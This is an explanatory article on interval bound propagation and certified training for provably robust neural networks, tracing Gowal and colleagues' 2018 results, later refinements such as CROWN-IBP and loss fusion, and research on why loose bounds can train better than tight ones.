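# The influence of Sven Gowal's interval bound propagation on certified training

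## What is interval bound propagation, and what did Gowal and his colleagues show?

Interval bound propagation (IBP) is a method for computing guaranteed limits on a neural network's outputs when its input may vary within a small range. It starts with a lower and an upper limit for each input value and computes new limits layer by layer until it has a pair for every output. This takes about as much computation as running the network twice. On an ordinary network, the limits are usually too wide to prove anything. In 2018, Gowal and his colleagues at DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, showed that networks trained with these crude limits could often be proved more robust than networks trained with much more precise ones. The result made IBP the standard baseline in certified training, the branch of machine learning that produces networks with provable resistance to small input changes.

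Sven Gowal, a researcher at DeepMind, was one of the work's three primary contributors, alongside Krishnamurthy Dvijotham and Robert Stanforth. *On the Effectiveness of Interval Bound Propagation for Training Verifiably Robust Models* (Gowal, Dvijotham and colleagues, 2018) reported results on two small image datasets. *Scalable Verified Training for Provably Robust Image Classification* (Gowal, Dvijotham and colleagues, 2019), a later version of the same work for the computer-vision conference ICCV, added two more datasets.

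### Attacks and proofs

An adversarial perturbation is a small change that an attacker makes to an input so that the network answers wrongly. The perturbation radius, written ε, is the most the attacker may change each input value. Pixel values run from 0 to 1, so ε = 8/255 lets every colour value in a photograph move by up to 8 of its 255 steps, which is only faintly visible. Gowal and colleagues trained an ordinary classifier on CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs in ten classes. It misclassified 16.66% of the test images when they were unmodified and all of them when they were attacked at ε = 8/255.

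The attack was projected gradient descent (PGD). It starts from a point inside the allowed range, takes small steps in directions that increase the network's loss, and moves the point back inside whenever a step leaves the range. Aleksander Madry and colleagues had built a defence on it, adversarial training, which attacks the network at every training step and trains it on the resulting inputs. Networks trained this way resist PGD and many other attacks well.

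Withstanding a PGD attack is evidence of robustness but not proof, because PGD returns the worst perturbation it found, and a worse one may exist. The loss it reaches is therefore only a lower bound on the true worst-case loss. The supplement to the Gowal paper gives an example from MNIST, a dataset of handwritten digits, using a network trained for robustness at ε = 0.1. PGD attacked an image of an "eight" for 200 steps from each of ten random starting points, and the network still classified the image as an "eight" under the worst perturbation PGD found. An exhaustive solver then found a perturbation of the same size that made the network classify it as a "two". The harmful perturbations were in one corner of the allowed range. PGD's steps tended to bounce between the edges and miss that corner, and over much of the range the gradient didn't point towards it.

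The solver in that story was a complete verifier, a program that, given enough time, determines exactly whether a network is robust at an input. It used mixed-integer programming (MIP). The networks consist of linear operations and ReLU units, which pass positive values on and replace negative ones with zero. Once each unit is fixed as on or off, the remaining problem is linear and easy to solve, so the solver branches over the units whose state is uncertain. In the worst case it must try every combination, which is far too slow for a training loop that visits tens of thousands of images repeatedly.

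Certified training avoids the search by computing a quick-to-compute upper bound on the worst-case loss and training the network to lower it. The bound comes from a relaxation, a simplified description of the network's possible outputs that is guaranteed to include all of them. A loose relaxation can fail to certify an image on which the network is robust, but it never certifies an image on which the network is not robust.

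### The rules, and an example

IBP uses about the simplest relaxation there is, one interval for each neuron. Two rules are enough for most image classifiers. The first covers affine layers, which multiply the incoming values by a matrix of weights W and add a vector b (convolutions are of this kind too). Write each incoming interval as a centre μ and a radius r. The outgoing intervals then have

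centre μ′ = Wμ + b and radius r′ = |W|r,

where |W| holds the absolute values of the weights. A negative weight widens the output interval as much as a positive one does, because in the worst case every input sits at whichever end pushes the output in the same direction. The second rule covers the activation function. For ReLU, apply the function to both ends of the interval: a lower end l becomes max(0, l) and an upper end u becomes max(0, u). The same works for any function that never decreases, such as tanh. At the input, the centre is the image itself and every radius is ε.

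For each wrong class, IBP gives an upper bound on that class's score minus the right class's score under any allowed perturbation. If all these bounds are below zero, no wrong class can outscore the right one, so no allowed perturbation changes the prediction.

Suppose a network has two inputs, x₁ and x₂, and two hidden units, ReLU(x₁ − x₂) and ReLU(x₁ + x₂). The wrong-class score minus the right-class score equals the first unit minus the second. For the input (0.5, 0.5), the hidden units' intervals before ReLU have centres 0 and 1. Both intervals have radius 2ε because each row of |W| is (1, 1).

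| | ε = 0.1 | ε = 0.4 |
|---|---|---|
| x₁ − x₂ | −0.2 to 0.2 | −0.8 to 0.8 |
| x₁ + x₂ | 0.8 to 1.2 | 0.2 to 1.8 |
| First unit, after ReLU | 0 to 0.2 | 0 to 0.8 |
| Second unit, after ReLU | 0.8 to 1.2 | 0.2 to 1.8 |
| IBP upper bound on the score difference | 0.2 − 0.8 = −0.6 | 0.8 − 0.2 = +0.6 |
| True maximum of the score difference | −0.8 | −0.2 |

At ε = 0.1 the bound is negative, so IBP certifies the input. At ε = 0.4 the bound is +0.6, so IBP cannot certify it, even though the true maximum is −0.2 and the network is robust there. The bound is too loose because the last subtraction combines two extremes that cannot occur together. The first unit reaches 0.8 only when x₁ = 0.9 and x₂ = 0.1, while the second falls to 0.2 only when both inputs are 0.1. IBP computes a separate interval for each unit and does not record that both depend on the same x₁. For this network, the IBP bound is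 4ε − 1 and the true maximum is 2ε − 1, so IBP certifies radii up to 0.25 when the real limit is 0.5. In deeper networks, the error recurs at every layer and compounds.

### What the team inherited and what it added

Interval arithmetic goes back at least to the 1950s, and other researchers had already trained networks with it before Gowal and his colleagues published their work in 2018. In *Differentiable Abstract Interpretation for Provably Robust Neural Networks*, Mirman, Gehr and Vechev (2018) used abstract interpretation, a technique from program analysis that replaces a complicated set of possible values with a simpler shape containing it and pushes that shape through the computation. They offered several shapes with different trade-offs between speed and precision. The simplest was the Box, which uses one interval per neuron. Mirman's group states in a follow-up, *A Provable Defense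 for Deep Residual Networks* (2019), that the Box domain and interval bound propagation are the same thing. Dvijotham and others at DeepMind had also used these intervals, under the name "constant verifier". Gowal and his colleagues acknowledged both groups' earlier work and said their own contribution was in the loss function and the training procedure.

Part of that contribution was to merge the last layer with the comparison between two class scores. Both are linear, so they can be combined into a single linear step with no interval in between. Suppose a hidden unit h lies between 1 and 2, the wrong class scores h and the right class scores 2h. With separate intervals, the wrong class scores at most 2 and the right class at least 2, so the upper bound on the wrong score minus the right score is 0, which doesn't prove that the right class wins. Subtracting first gives −h, which is at most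 −1 and does prove it. Gowal and his colleagues call this eliding the last layer.

The team also changed the loss. It built a set of worst-case scores in which the right class gets its lowest possible value and every other class its highest, and fed them into cross-entropy, the ordinary loss for training classifiers. Mirman's group and Dvijotham's had instead used a softplus penalty, a smooth curve that charges for each violated comparison separately. The full objective is

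L = κ · L_fit + (1 − κ) · L_spec,

where L_fit is the cross-entropy on the unperturbed image, L_spec is the cross-entropy on the worst-case scores, and κ sets the balance between them.

The schedules for κ and ε mattered most. Training starts with κ = 1 and ε = 0, which is ordinary classifier training. After a warm-up, κ falls linearly, typically to 1/2, while ε rises linearly to its target. The rise took 10,000 of 60,000 training steps on MNIST and half of the 100,000 steps on CIFAR-10. The target can be larger than the test radius. The MNIST networks that did best at ε = 0.3 had trained at 0.4, and the CIFAR-10 networks trained at a radius 10% above the test radius. According to Gowal and colleagues, IBP appears to limit what a network of a given size can learn, so larger networks do better, but in a large network the intervals can grow rapidly from layer to layer before training has had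 time to shrink them. They give this as the reason for the slow start.

To see which of these changes improved the results, the team removed them in turn on MNIST at ε = 0.4, a large radius that is difficult for the method, but kept the ε schedule in every run. The figures below are verified error, the share of test images that the IBP bound fails to certify as correctly classified. Each is the median of ten training runs.

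| Loss and last layer | Small network | Medium network | Large network |
|---|---|---|---|
| Softplus, separate last layer | 30.09% | 20.24% | 18.32% |
| Softplus, merged last layer | 26.21% | 19.96% | 18.03% |
| Cross-entropy, separate last layer | 25.67% | 18.10% | 16.39% |
| Cross-entropy, merged last layer | 24.94% | 18.02% | 16.33% |

Merging the last layer improves the small network by almost four points under the softplus loss but hardly affects the large one. Cross-entropy adds about two points even at the largest size. The table has no row for the ε schedule because no network trained successfully without it. The best run without the schedule reached 11.35% accuracy, the same as classifying every MNIST image as a one.

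### The results

For the main comparison, Gowal and his colleagues checked the trained networks with the MIP solver instead of IBP. Earlier work had found that a network trained on one kind of bound is often easy to verify only with that bound, so an exact check compares methods more fairly. They gave the solver ten minutes per image. If it ran out of time, they tried a faster linear relaxation, and if that also failed, they counted the image as an error. The reported verified error can therefore be higher than the true figure, but not lower.

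The table shows the best IBP network for each setting next to the lowest verified error that the paper quotes from earlier publications. Most of those earlier figures come from other network designs and looser verification methods. SVHN is a dataset of photographed house numbers.

| Dataset and ε | Clean error | Verified error, IBP bound | Verified error, exact solver | Earlier published figure |
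|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, 0.1 | 1.06% | 2.92% | 2.23% | 3.67% |
| MNIST, 0.2 | 1.66% | 4.53% | 4.48% | 10.21% |
| MNIST, 0.3 | 1.66% | 8.21% | 8.05% | 19.32% |
| MNIST, 0.4 | 1.66% | 15.01% | 14.88% | none |
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | 29.84% | 55.88% | 49.98% | 46.11% |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | 50.51% | 68.44% | 67.96% | 73.33% (at 7.65/255) |
| SVHN, 0.01 | 14.82% | 39.35% | 37.60% | 37.56% |

IBP's most striking result at the time was on MNIST at ε = 0.3, where it reached 8.05% verified error and 1.66% clean error, the error on unperturbed images. The previous best verified error, 19.32%, came from Kai Xiao and colleagues, who had trained networks to have few uncertain ReLU units so that a MIP solver could finish quickly. The main rival certified-training method, from Eric Wong and colleagues, bounds the network with a tighter relaxation based on linear programming. Gowal's team used that method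 to train its own small and medium networks, and the best result at ε = 0.3 was 26.92% verified error and 13.52% clean error. Some of IBP's advantage over Wong's method comes from network size, since the team could not get Wong's method to run on its largest network.

On CIFAR-10, IBP reached 67.96% verified error at a radius of 8/255. The paper highlights the comparison with Wong's published 78.22%, but Dvijotham's earlier method came closer, with 73.33% at a slightly smaller radius. At 2/255, Wong's published network did better than IBP, with 46.11% verified error against 49.98%. Gowal's team remarked that Wong's method seemed more effective in general when the radius was small, and the team's MNIST curves showed the same pattern. The results on SVHN were close to a tie.

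Training with IBP was also fast. On one graphics card, an epoch (a single pass through the training data) for the small MNIST network took 1.5 seconds with ordinary training, 3.5 seconds with IBP, 8.5 seconds with PGD adversarial training and 2 minutes with Wong's method. The team used much of the time saved to train for more epochs. Its CIFAR-10 networks trained for 3,200 epochs on 32 of Google's specialised processors. A shorter run of 350 epochs, with far smaller batches, reached 71.70% verified error at 8/255.

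IBP needed little enough computation that Gowal and his colleagues could also try it on ImageNet, a collection of photographs in a thousand classes, which they shrank to 64×64 pixels. At ε = 1/255, a network with 1.8 million hidden units reached 93.87% verified error, compared with 99.9% for random guessing. They used the IBP bound alone because the exact solver was too slow. They knew of no earlier network with any proved robustness of this kind on ImageNet. But the network was a poor classifier. It got 84.04% of unperturbed images wrong, compared with 48.84% for ordinary training and 51.52% for adversarial training. The adversarially trained network also withstood PGD far better, with 70.03% error under attack against 90.88% for IBP, although it had no guarantee of robustness.

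Perhaps the paper's most interesting finding is that training can make the IBP bound nearly exact (see the two middle columns of the table). On a network chosen at random, the bound would be far from the truth, as in the two-unit example above. But on the MNIST network at ε = 0.3, IBP alone gives 8.21% verified error and the exact solver gives 8.05%. Hours of exhaustive search therefore certify only 16 more images out of 10,000 than IBP, which takes two passes through the network. The team also tracked the bound in a toy network with two inputs. The interval box around the outputs began far larger than the true set of outputs and shrank towards it within 800 training steps. Later theory has tried to explain why this happens. The bound is loosest on CIFAR-10 at ε = 2/255, where IBP also lost to Wong's method. There the exact solver certifies almost six percentage points more of the test set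 than IBP does.

### A correction

The 67.96% verified error for CIFAR-10 at 8/255 required an extra loss term from PGD adversarial training in addition to the two-term loss. This correction appeared in a footnote in Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2019), *Towards Stable and Efficient Training of Verifiably Robust Neural Networks*, citing direct communication with Gowal's team. The paper introduced a successor method called CROWN-IBP, and Gowal and Stanforth were among its co-authors. Without the extra term, the verified error was 72.91% by the exact solver, or 73.52% by the IBP bound.

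The first of those numbers is the CIFAR-10 result from the 2018 preprint, so the five-point improvement between the preprint and the conference paper depended on adding an attack to the training. Plain IBP still beats Wong's 78.22% by a clear margin. Its lead over Dvijotham's 73.33% shrinks from more than five points to less than half a point, and disappears when the comparison uses the IBP bound, although Dvijotham's figure was for a slightly easier radius. The footnote corrects only the CIFAR-10 entry at 8/255, and the MNIST results, where the gains were largest, stand as published.

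## How did interval bound propagation become the standard baseline?

Gowal and colleagues ended their 2018 paper with the hope that its results could "serve as a useful baseline", and they released their code. The main obstacle to using their method was unstable training. A newly initialised network's intervals are so wide that the worst-case loss gives the optimiser little useful direction, and Zhang and colleagues found that training on IBP bounds alone often diverged. The 2018 method dealt with this by increasing ε slowly, which made training runs very long. Three papers between 2019 and 2021 removed most of the difficulty, and researchers now compare against the version of IBP from the last of them.

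### CROWN-IBP

Zhang and colleagues reasoned that IBP needs a tighter bound mainly early in training, because its intervals are nearly exact once a network has adapted to them. Their method, CROWN-IBP, therefore starts training with a tighter bound and gradually moves to plain IBP. Huan Zhang did part of the work as an intern at DeepMind, and the main experiments used the code and network designs from the 2018 paper.

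The tighter bound is in the style of CROWN, a verification method from 2018 that replaces each ReLU with straight lines. If a unit's input z is certain to be positive or certain to be negative, the ReLU is already a straight line over that range. Otherwise z lies between some l below zero and some u above zero. The unit's output is then never above the line u(z − l)/(u − l), which joins the two ends of the ReLU's graph, and never below a line through the origin with slope 0 or 1, whichever fits better. With lines in place of the ReLUs, the whole network becomes one linear function of the input, and its worst case is easy to find by setting each pixel to the worse end of its range.

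For each batch of images, CROWN-IBP does the following.

1. An IBP forward pass computes an interval for every hidden neuron. It also gives an IBP upper bound on each score difference, meaning a wrong class's score minus the right class's.
2. A backward pass starts from the score differences and works back to the input. At each ReLU it substitutes the upper or the lower line, depending on the sign of the weight in front of it, with l and u taken from the forward pass. The result is a second upper bound on each score difference.
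3. The method averages the two bounds, with weight β on the CROWN-style bound and 1 − β on the IBP bound. An average of two valid upper bounds is also valid, so the loss stays sound.
4. The averaged bounds take the place of the IBP bounds in the 2018 loss, which keeps its weight κ.

β usually falls linearly from 1 to 0 while ε rises to its target. Once β reaches 0, training uses only IBP, without the backward bounding pass.

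The two-unit network from the earlier example illustrates the backward pass. At ε = 0.3, the first unit's input x₁ − x₂ lies between −0.6 and 0.6, so its output is at most 0.5(x₁ − x₂) + 0.3. The second unit's input is always positive, so its output is exactly x₁ + x₂. Subtracting gives an upper bound of 0.3 − 0.5x₁ − 1.5x₂ on the score difference. The bound is largest when both inputs are at their minimum of 0.2, where it equals −0.1, so the network is certified. The true maximum is −0.4, but IBP gives an upper bound of +0.2, which is too loose to certify the network. The linear bound is tighter because it keeps x₁ and x₂ in the formula until the end, so both units must use the same input values.

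Full CROWN would be far too slow for training. It needs an interval for every hidden neuron before it can draw the lines, and it computes those intervals with backward passes too. For a network with L layers of n neurons each, this takes roughly Ln times as long as running the network. CROWN-IBP gets the hidden intervals from IBP and works backward only from the outputs, so the factor drops to about the number of classes, which is ten for MNIST and CIFAR-10. Training with CROWN-IBP took 1.5 to 3.5 times as long as with IBP. On one medium-sized CIFAR-10 network, IBP took 1,407 seconds, CROWN-IBP 4,137 seconds and Wong's method 51,145 seconds.

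Zhang's team made an exception to the β schedule for CIFAR-10 at ε = 2/255. Wong's linear relaxation had beaten IBP there, so the team kept β at 1 throughout training instead of switching to plain IBP. It also certified the finished networks with the CROWN-IBP bound. All the other figures in the table below are verified errors from the IBP bound. The middle column gives the best result Zhang's team got by training the same large network with plain IBP.

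| Dataset and ε | IBP, 2018 recipe | IBP, best rerun | CROWN-IBP |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, 0.3 | 8.21% | 8.47% | 7.02% |
| MNIST, 0.4 | 15.01% | 14.80% | 12.06% |
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | 55.88% | 55.19% | 46.03% |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | 73.52% (without the PGD term) | 70.81% | 66.94% |

CROWN-IBP does better in every setting, but the two CIFAR-10 gaps also depend on how the networks were certified and trained. At 2/255, part of the ten-point gap comes from the certification method. The exact solver had already brought the 2018 network's verified error down to 49.98%, which leaves a gap of about four points. At 8/255, where the table uses the corrected 2018 figure, Zhang's reruns also narrowed the gap. Plain IBP reached a verified error of 70.81% with a slightly different schedule, in which κ fell to 0 instead of 1/2. That schedule raises the error on unperturbed images, which was 58.43% in the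 reruns, compared with 49.01% when κ fell to 1/2. CROWN-IBP improved this trade-off too, lowering clean error from roughly 55% to 45% at a verified error of 70%.

Reliability matters about as much as the best score in a method that others will build on. Zhang's team trained 18 small and medium network designs on MNIST and 17 on CIFAR-10, with ε rising over 10 to 60 epochs on MNIST and 30 to 120 on CIFAR-10. Some of the biggest differences between IBP and CROWN-IBP were in the worst runs. Among ten small MNIST networks at ε = 0.4, with κ fixed at 0, the median verified error was nearly the same, 18.89% for IBP and 18.57% for CROWN-IBP, but the worst was 37.42% for IBP and 24.56% for CROWN-IBP. Among eight medium CIFAR-10 networks at 8/255, with κ falling to 1/2, IBP's worst run failed, with a verified error of 97.93%, while CROWN-IBP's worst was 76.66%. Measurements during training fit the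 team's explanation, with the CROWN-style bound much tighter than the IBP bound early in the schedule and the difference close to zero by the end.

### Loss fusion

CROWN-IBP still had to work backward from every class, which is manageable with ten classes but less so with the 200 in Tiny ImageNet or the 1,000 in ImageNet. In *Automatic Perturbation Analysis for Scalable Certified Robustness and Beyond*, Xu, Shi and colleagues (2020) removed this per-class computation with a rearrangement they call loss fusion.

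The cross-entropy loss on one image equals log S, where S is the sum of exp(dᵢ) over all classes and dᵢ is class i's score minus the correct class's score. CROWN-IBP bounds each dᵢ separately and then puts the bounds into this formula. Loss fusion treats S as the network's output, so there is only one number to bound, and one backward computation is enough for any number of classes. Xu's team proved that, given the same starting bounds on the dᵢ, the fused bound is at least as tight. Separate bounds combine the worst values for all the wrong classes, even when no single perturbation could produce them all at once.

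On a seven-layer CIFAR-10 network, an epoch took 12 seconds with ordinary training, 22 with IBP, 56 with CROWN-IBP and 33 with CROWN-IBP plus loss fusion. On Tiny ImageNet, CROWN-IBP ran out of memory without loss fusion. With loss fusion, Xu and colleagues reached 84.14% verified error at ε = 1/255. On ImageNet shrunk to 64×64 pixels, they reached 91.27%, compared with 93.87% in the 2018 paper, at almost the same clean error. Their best verified error on CIFAR-10 at ε = 8/255 was 66.62%. They beat IBP on the same networks by two to three points on CIFAR-10 but only about one point on Tiny ImageNet.

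The paper's software may have mattered as much as these scores. Researchers had previously derived linear bounds by hand for each new type of network. Xu's team released auto_LiRPA, an open-source library that derives them automatically, much as standard machine-learning software derives gradients.

### Shorter training for plain IBP

By 2020, a training step with either method needed only two to five times as much computation as an ordinary one, but the best CIFAR-10 results still took 2,000 to 3,200 epochs. In *Fast Certified Robust Training with Short Warmup*, Shi, Wang and colleagues (2021) traced this to two problems, both of which they could treat without CROWN.

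One was the choice of initial weights. Suppose each neuron in a layer has n inputs, and write E|W| for the average absolute weight. On average, an affine layer multiplies the width of the intervals by n·E|W|, and the ReLU halves it, so each layer changes the width by a factor of

(n/2) · E|W|.

Standard initialisation schemes scale the weights so that ordinary signals stay about the same size from layer to layer. The weights have random signs, so the signals partly cancel, but interval widths only add up and therefore grow. With the widely used Xavier scheme, a layer with n inputs widens the intervals by a factor of √n/4, which is about 45 when n is 32,768. Shi's team instead drew the weights from a normal distribution with standard deviation √(2π)/n, which makes the factor exactly 1.

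The other problem was dead neurons. If a ReLU's input interval lies entirely below zero, its output is always zero, so the output interval has no width. Switching neurons off is therefore an easy way to tighten the bounds, and IBP training switched off too many, especially when the warm-up was short. A neuron that is always off contributes nothing to classification and passes no gradient back.

To keep more neurons active, the team put batch normalisation after every layer. It rescales a layer's values to a steady mean and spread, and also centres the intervals near zero, so that fewer fall wholly below it. Earlier certified networks had used it in some layers or in none. The team also added two penalties that apply while ε is rising, one for layers whose intervals are much wider than the input's and one for an imbalance between active and inactive neurons. Both fade out as ε reaches its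 target, and the rest of training uses the plain IBP loss.

With these changes, IBP reached 65.03% verified error on CIFAR-10 at 8/255 after 160 epochs, and averaged 65.58% over five runs. Both figures were lower than CROWN-IBP's after thousands of epochs. On Tiny ImageNet, IBP reached 82.36% in 80 epochs, compared with Xu's 84.14% in 800. The CIFAR-10 run took under three hours on one graphics card, while the 2018 recipe took more than eleven hours on four.

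Shi and colleagues also measured what each change contributed. These are average verified errors on CIFAR-10 at 8/255 after 160 epochs.

| Changes to IBP training | Verified error |
|---|---|
| None | 69.43% |
| Batch normalisation, convolutional layers only | 69.21% |
| Batch normalisation, every layer | 67.01% |
| Every layer, plus new initialisation | 67.63% |
| Every layer, plus both penalties | 66.34% |
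| All changes | 65.58% |

The largest single gain came from normalising the one fully connected hidden layer that earlier networks had left unnormalised. The new initialisation helped only when combined with the penalties. The starting point of 69.43% was already four points better than the 2018 recipe without its PGD term, so some of the overall progress probably came from a newer network design and from training on the worst-case loss alone.

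In the same experiments, CROWN-IBP with loss fusion did worse than plain IBP. With full batch normalisation and 160 epochs, its average error was 69.67%, against 67.01% for IBP without the new initialisation or penalties. Shi's team found that CROWN-IBP needs a longer schedule to do well. Once IBP could train quickly by itself, there was much less reason to spend extra computation on the tighter bound. Mao, Balauca and Vechev (2025) write in *CTBENCH*, a benchmark of certified training methods, that researchers turned to improving IBP.

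### Which IBP later papers mean

In later results tables, "IBP" usually means the version by Shi's team rather than the 2018 recipe. Mao and colleagues state this convention and use "CROWN-IBP" for the version with loss fusion. They also note that all the newer IBP-based methods in their benchmark use Shi's training changes.

The difference between the two IBP scores is large enough to mislead a reader. For CIFAR-10 at 8/255, Mao's team lists a published IBP score of 34.97% certified accuracy, which corresponds to Shi's 65.03% verified error. The 2018 recipe without its PGD term reached 26.48%. A later method that beats "IBP" by one point is therefore more than nine points ahead of what Gowal's team originally achieved with intervals alone.

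### Uses beyond images

The interval rules work for any input that varies within known limits. In *Achieving Verified Robustness to Symbol Substitutions via Interval Bound Propagation* (2019), Huang and colleagues, including Gowal, applied them to text in which an attacker may swap words or characters. They enclosed all the allowed alterations in a larger set, found each first-layer neuron's lowest and highest values over that set, and propagated those intervals through the remaining layers. Xu and colleagues later tested a sentiment classifier against an attacker who could replace up to six words with synonyms. IBP certified 0.6% of the test sentences after ordinary training and 76.2% after IBP training, while accuracy on unaltered sentences fell from 84.9% to 79.8%.

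Sosnin, Wicker and colleagues (2025), in *Abstract Gradient Training*, put intervals around a network's weights instead of its inputs, to limit the damage that tampered training data can do. They update them at every training step, so the final intervals contain every set of weights that the allowed tampering could produce if the starting weights, the order of the data and the training settings stay fixed.

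In *Quantum Interval Bound Propagation for Certified Training of Quantum Neural Networks*, Andrews, Kim and Mishra (2026) applied the 2018 rules, two-part loss and schedules to small quantum classifiers. A four-qubit model for two classes of handwritten digit had 96.36% test accuracy and 95.37% certified accuracy at ε = 0.001. With ten qubits, test accuracy was 98.01%, but the intervals were so loose that certified accuracy was only 58.30%.

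## Why do loose bounds train better than tight ones?

Training on IBP's loose intervals often gives higher certified accuracy than training on tighter bounds, even though a tighter bound is closer to the true worst-case loss and so should produce a more robust network. Researchers call this the paradox of certified training. In *On the Paradox of Certified Training*, Jovanović, Balunović and colleagues (2021) trained the same small convolutional network on MNIST with five relaxations and certified each result at ε = 0.3 with the relaxation used to train it. To compare tightness, they applied all five to one ordinarily trained network and measured the area under the curve of certified accuracy against radius, where a larger area means a tighter relaxation.

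| Relaxation | Treatment of a ReLU that may be on or off | Tightness | Certified accuracy after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| IBP | An interval, as for every other neuron | 0.73 | 86.8% |
| hBox | An interval, with exact linear relations elsewhere | 1.76 | 83.7% |
| CROWN-IBP's bound alone | CROWN's lines, drawn from IBP intervals | 2.15 | 75.4% |
| DeepZ (equivalent to Wong's relaxation) | Two parallel lines | 3.00 | 69.8% |
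| CROWN | A sloping line above, a line of slope 0 or 1 below | 3.36 | 70.2% |

IBP also came first on SVHN, CIFAR-10 and one of two Fashion-MNIST networks. On the other Fashion-MNIST network, CROWN-IBP's bound beat it by 0.7 points.

The gap between IBP and hBox is the hardest to explain, because hBox is strictly tighter. On any network, it certifies every image that IBP certifies. The weights with the highest possible IBP-certified accuracy would score at least as high under hBox, so with a perfect optimiser, hBox would at least match IBP. Jovanović's team proved this for any strictly tighter relaxation. The three-point shortfall of hBox therefore comes from the way training searches for weights.

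The theorem does not cover CROWN, which is tighter than IBP on most networks but not all. Zhang and colleagues trained a four-layer MNIST network with IBP and verified it at ε = 0.3 with both bounds. The verified error was 10.68% with IBP and 65.26% with CROWN.

*Towards Evaluating and Training Verifiably Robust Neural Networks* (Lyu, Guo and colleagues, 2021) traced this reversal to CROWN's choice of lines. Suppose a ReLU's input lies between −0.5 and 0.6. CROWN's default rule selects the lower line with slope 1, which leaves the smaller area between the two lines. At the left end, that line drops to −0.5, whereas IBP's lower limit is 0, the lowest value a ReLU can output. Lyu's team proved that CROWN is never looser than IBP if its lines are always at least as tight as IBP's constant limits. On an IBP-trained CIFAR-10 network at 8/255, choosing lines this way cut the verified error under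 CROWN-IBP's bound from 85.66% to 70.01%, just below IBP's 70.10%. The gain over IBP is small because most ReLUs in that network were off throughout the allowed range, and both methods use the same lines for those units. In an ordinarily trained network, more than 95% of the ReLUs could be either on or off, and the tighter lines helped a lot.

### Over-regularisation

Zhang's team conjectured early on that linear relaxations gave poor results because they over-regularise the network, keeping its weights too small to fit the data well. They trained a small MNIST network with Wong's method, raising ε from 0 to 0.3 over 60 epochs, and tracked the size of the weights in its second convolutional layer. The weights did not grow, and from about ε = 0.2 they began to shrink while the verified error climbed. With CROWN-IBP, the weights kept growing without a similar rise in verified error.

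This is a correlation in one small network, and it does not explain why the weights stop growing. Lee, Lee and colleagues (2021), in *Towards Better Understanding of Training Certifiably Robust Models against Adversarial Examples*, suggested that the small weights may be a symptom of how training begins. Training starts at a small ε, where a tight bound soon reaches a low loss. If the optimiser then cannot move far from those early weights, the network stays fitted to small perturbations and has too little capacity left when ε grows.

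### A rough loss surface

To find what might trap the optimiser, Lee's team measured how much the loss varied along each gradient step during CIFAR-10 training. It varied little with IBP and much more with Wong's method and with CROWN-IBP's bound alone. They connect this to the linear function of the input that each relaxation produces as its final bound. Its coefficients depend on the weights, and when the coefficients change abruptly from one step to the next, so does the gradient of the loss. IBP's final bound is a constant with no such coefficients, so it doesn't have this source of instability.

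They then designed a relaxation that keeps CROWN-IBP's structure but adjusts the slopes of the lower lines with one optimisation step. This tightens the bound and sets many slopes to zero, which smooths the surface. The table gives verified errors for a small CIFAR-10 network.

| ε | IBP | CROWN-IBP's bound alone | Wong's method | Lee's method |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2/255 | 55.39% | 50.15% | 48.50% | 49.42% |
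| 4/255 | 62.80% | 64.47% | 61.88% | 61.52% |
| 8/255 | 70.95% | 75.37% | 73.02% | 69.70% |
| 16/255 | 78.26% | 84.42% | 82.07% | 77.87% |

The paradox therefore depends on the radius. Both older tight methods beat IBP at 2/255 but lose to it at 8/255. Lee's method beats IBP at every radius, as expected if tightness and smoothness both matter, but its margin at the largest radii is about one point or less.

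Jovanović's team separated roughness into two properties. A relaxation is continuous if its output bounds never jump when the weights change slightly. CROWN is not continuous. Suppose a network has an input x between −1 and 1, a hidden unit ReLU(x + w) with an adjustable weight w, and the output ReLU(x + w) + 1. For w between −1 and 1, the smallest possible output is 1. When w is zero or negative, CROWN uses 0 as the lower line for the ReLU and gets the correct lower bound of 1. When w is positive, it uses the line x + w, whose minimum is w − 1, and the lower bound on the output becomes w. The bound drops from 1 to almost 0 as w rises past zero, and the gradient on either side does not reflect this drop. IBP's lower bound is 1 throughout. hBox also has jumps, at the points where a ReLU changes from uncertain to always on.

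The second property, sensitivity, describes how complicated the bounds are as functions of the weights. If the first-layer weights move a distance δ along the gradient, each output bound becomes a polynomial in δ or a ratio of polynomials, and the sensitivity is the highest degree that can occur. For IBP and hBox it is 1, so the bounds are piecewise linear in δ. CROWN and DeepZ use lines of slope u/(u − l), which puts δ into denominators, and every further layer combines many such fractions. With three affine layers of 100 neurons each, the formula from Jovanović's team allows a degree of up to 60,000. Such functions can have many poor local optima where gradient descent gets stuck.

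Of the five relaxations, only IBP is both continuous and insensitive. This fits the results, but five cases are too few to show whether discontinuity or sensitivity harms training. The team therefore built modified relaxations, each meant to repair one fault, but the repairs caused new ones. For example, holding CROWN's lower line at slope 1 removes the switch at w = 0 but creates a jump elsewhere and loosens the bound. None of the modified relaxations beat IBP.

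In a cleaner test, the team deliberately loosened IBP's bounds in two ways. The first version widened every interval by 1 on each side before each ReLU. The second widened each side by an amount between 0 and 1 that jumped as the interval's ends moved, which made the bounds strictly tighter than in the first version but discontinuous. On MNIST, the first version reached 80.0% certified accuracy. The second reached 81.8% with few jumps, but with a thousand times as many it averaged 57.0% and varied widely between runs. Evidently, enough jumps can outweigh the advantage of tighter bounds.

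### Smoothing the surface

If roughness is the main obstacle, removing it should let tight bounds outperform loose ones. *Gaussian Loss Smoothing Enables Certified Training with Tight Convex Relaxations* (Balauca, Müller and colleagues, 2024) tests this by replacing the loss at the current weights with its average over many nearby weights, sampled by adding Gaussian noise. The paper proves that the averaged loss is continuous and differentiable even where the original loss jumps.

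Calculating the average exactly would take too much computation, so they tested two approximations. The first, PGPE, evaluates the loss at 256 noisy copies of the network and uses those values to estimate which way to move the parameters. The table compares it with ordinary gradient training on a network of only 5,000 to 7,000 parameters. All figures are certified accuracies from a complete verifier, so a loose training bound does not lower a network's score during evaluation.

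| Dataset and ε | IBP, ordinary | CROWN, ordinary | IBP, smoothed | CROWN, smoothed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, 0.1 | 91.23% | 90.04% | 87.02% | 91.53% |
| MNIST, 0.3 | 77.23% | 66.69% | 74.00% | 74.28% |
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | 37.69% | 36.72% | 34.09% | 38.95% |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | 25.72% | 22.97% | 21.75% | 22.19% |

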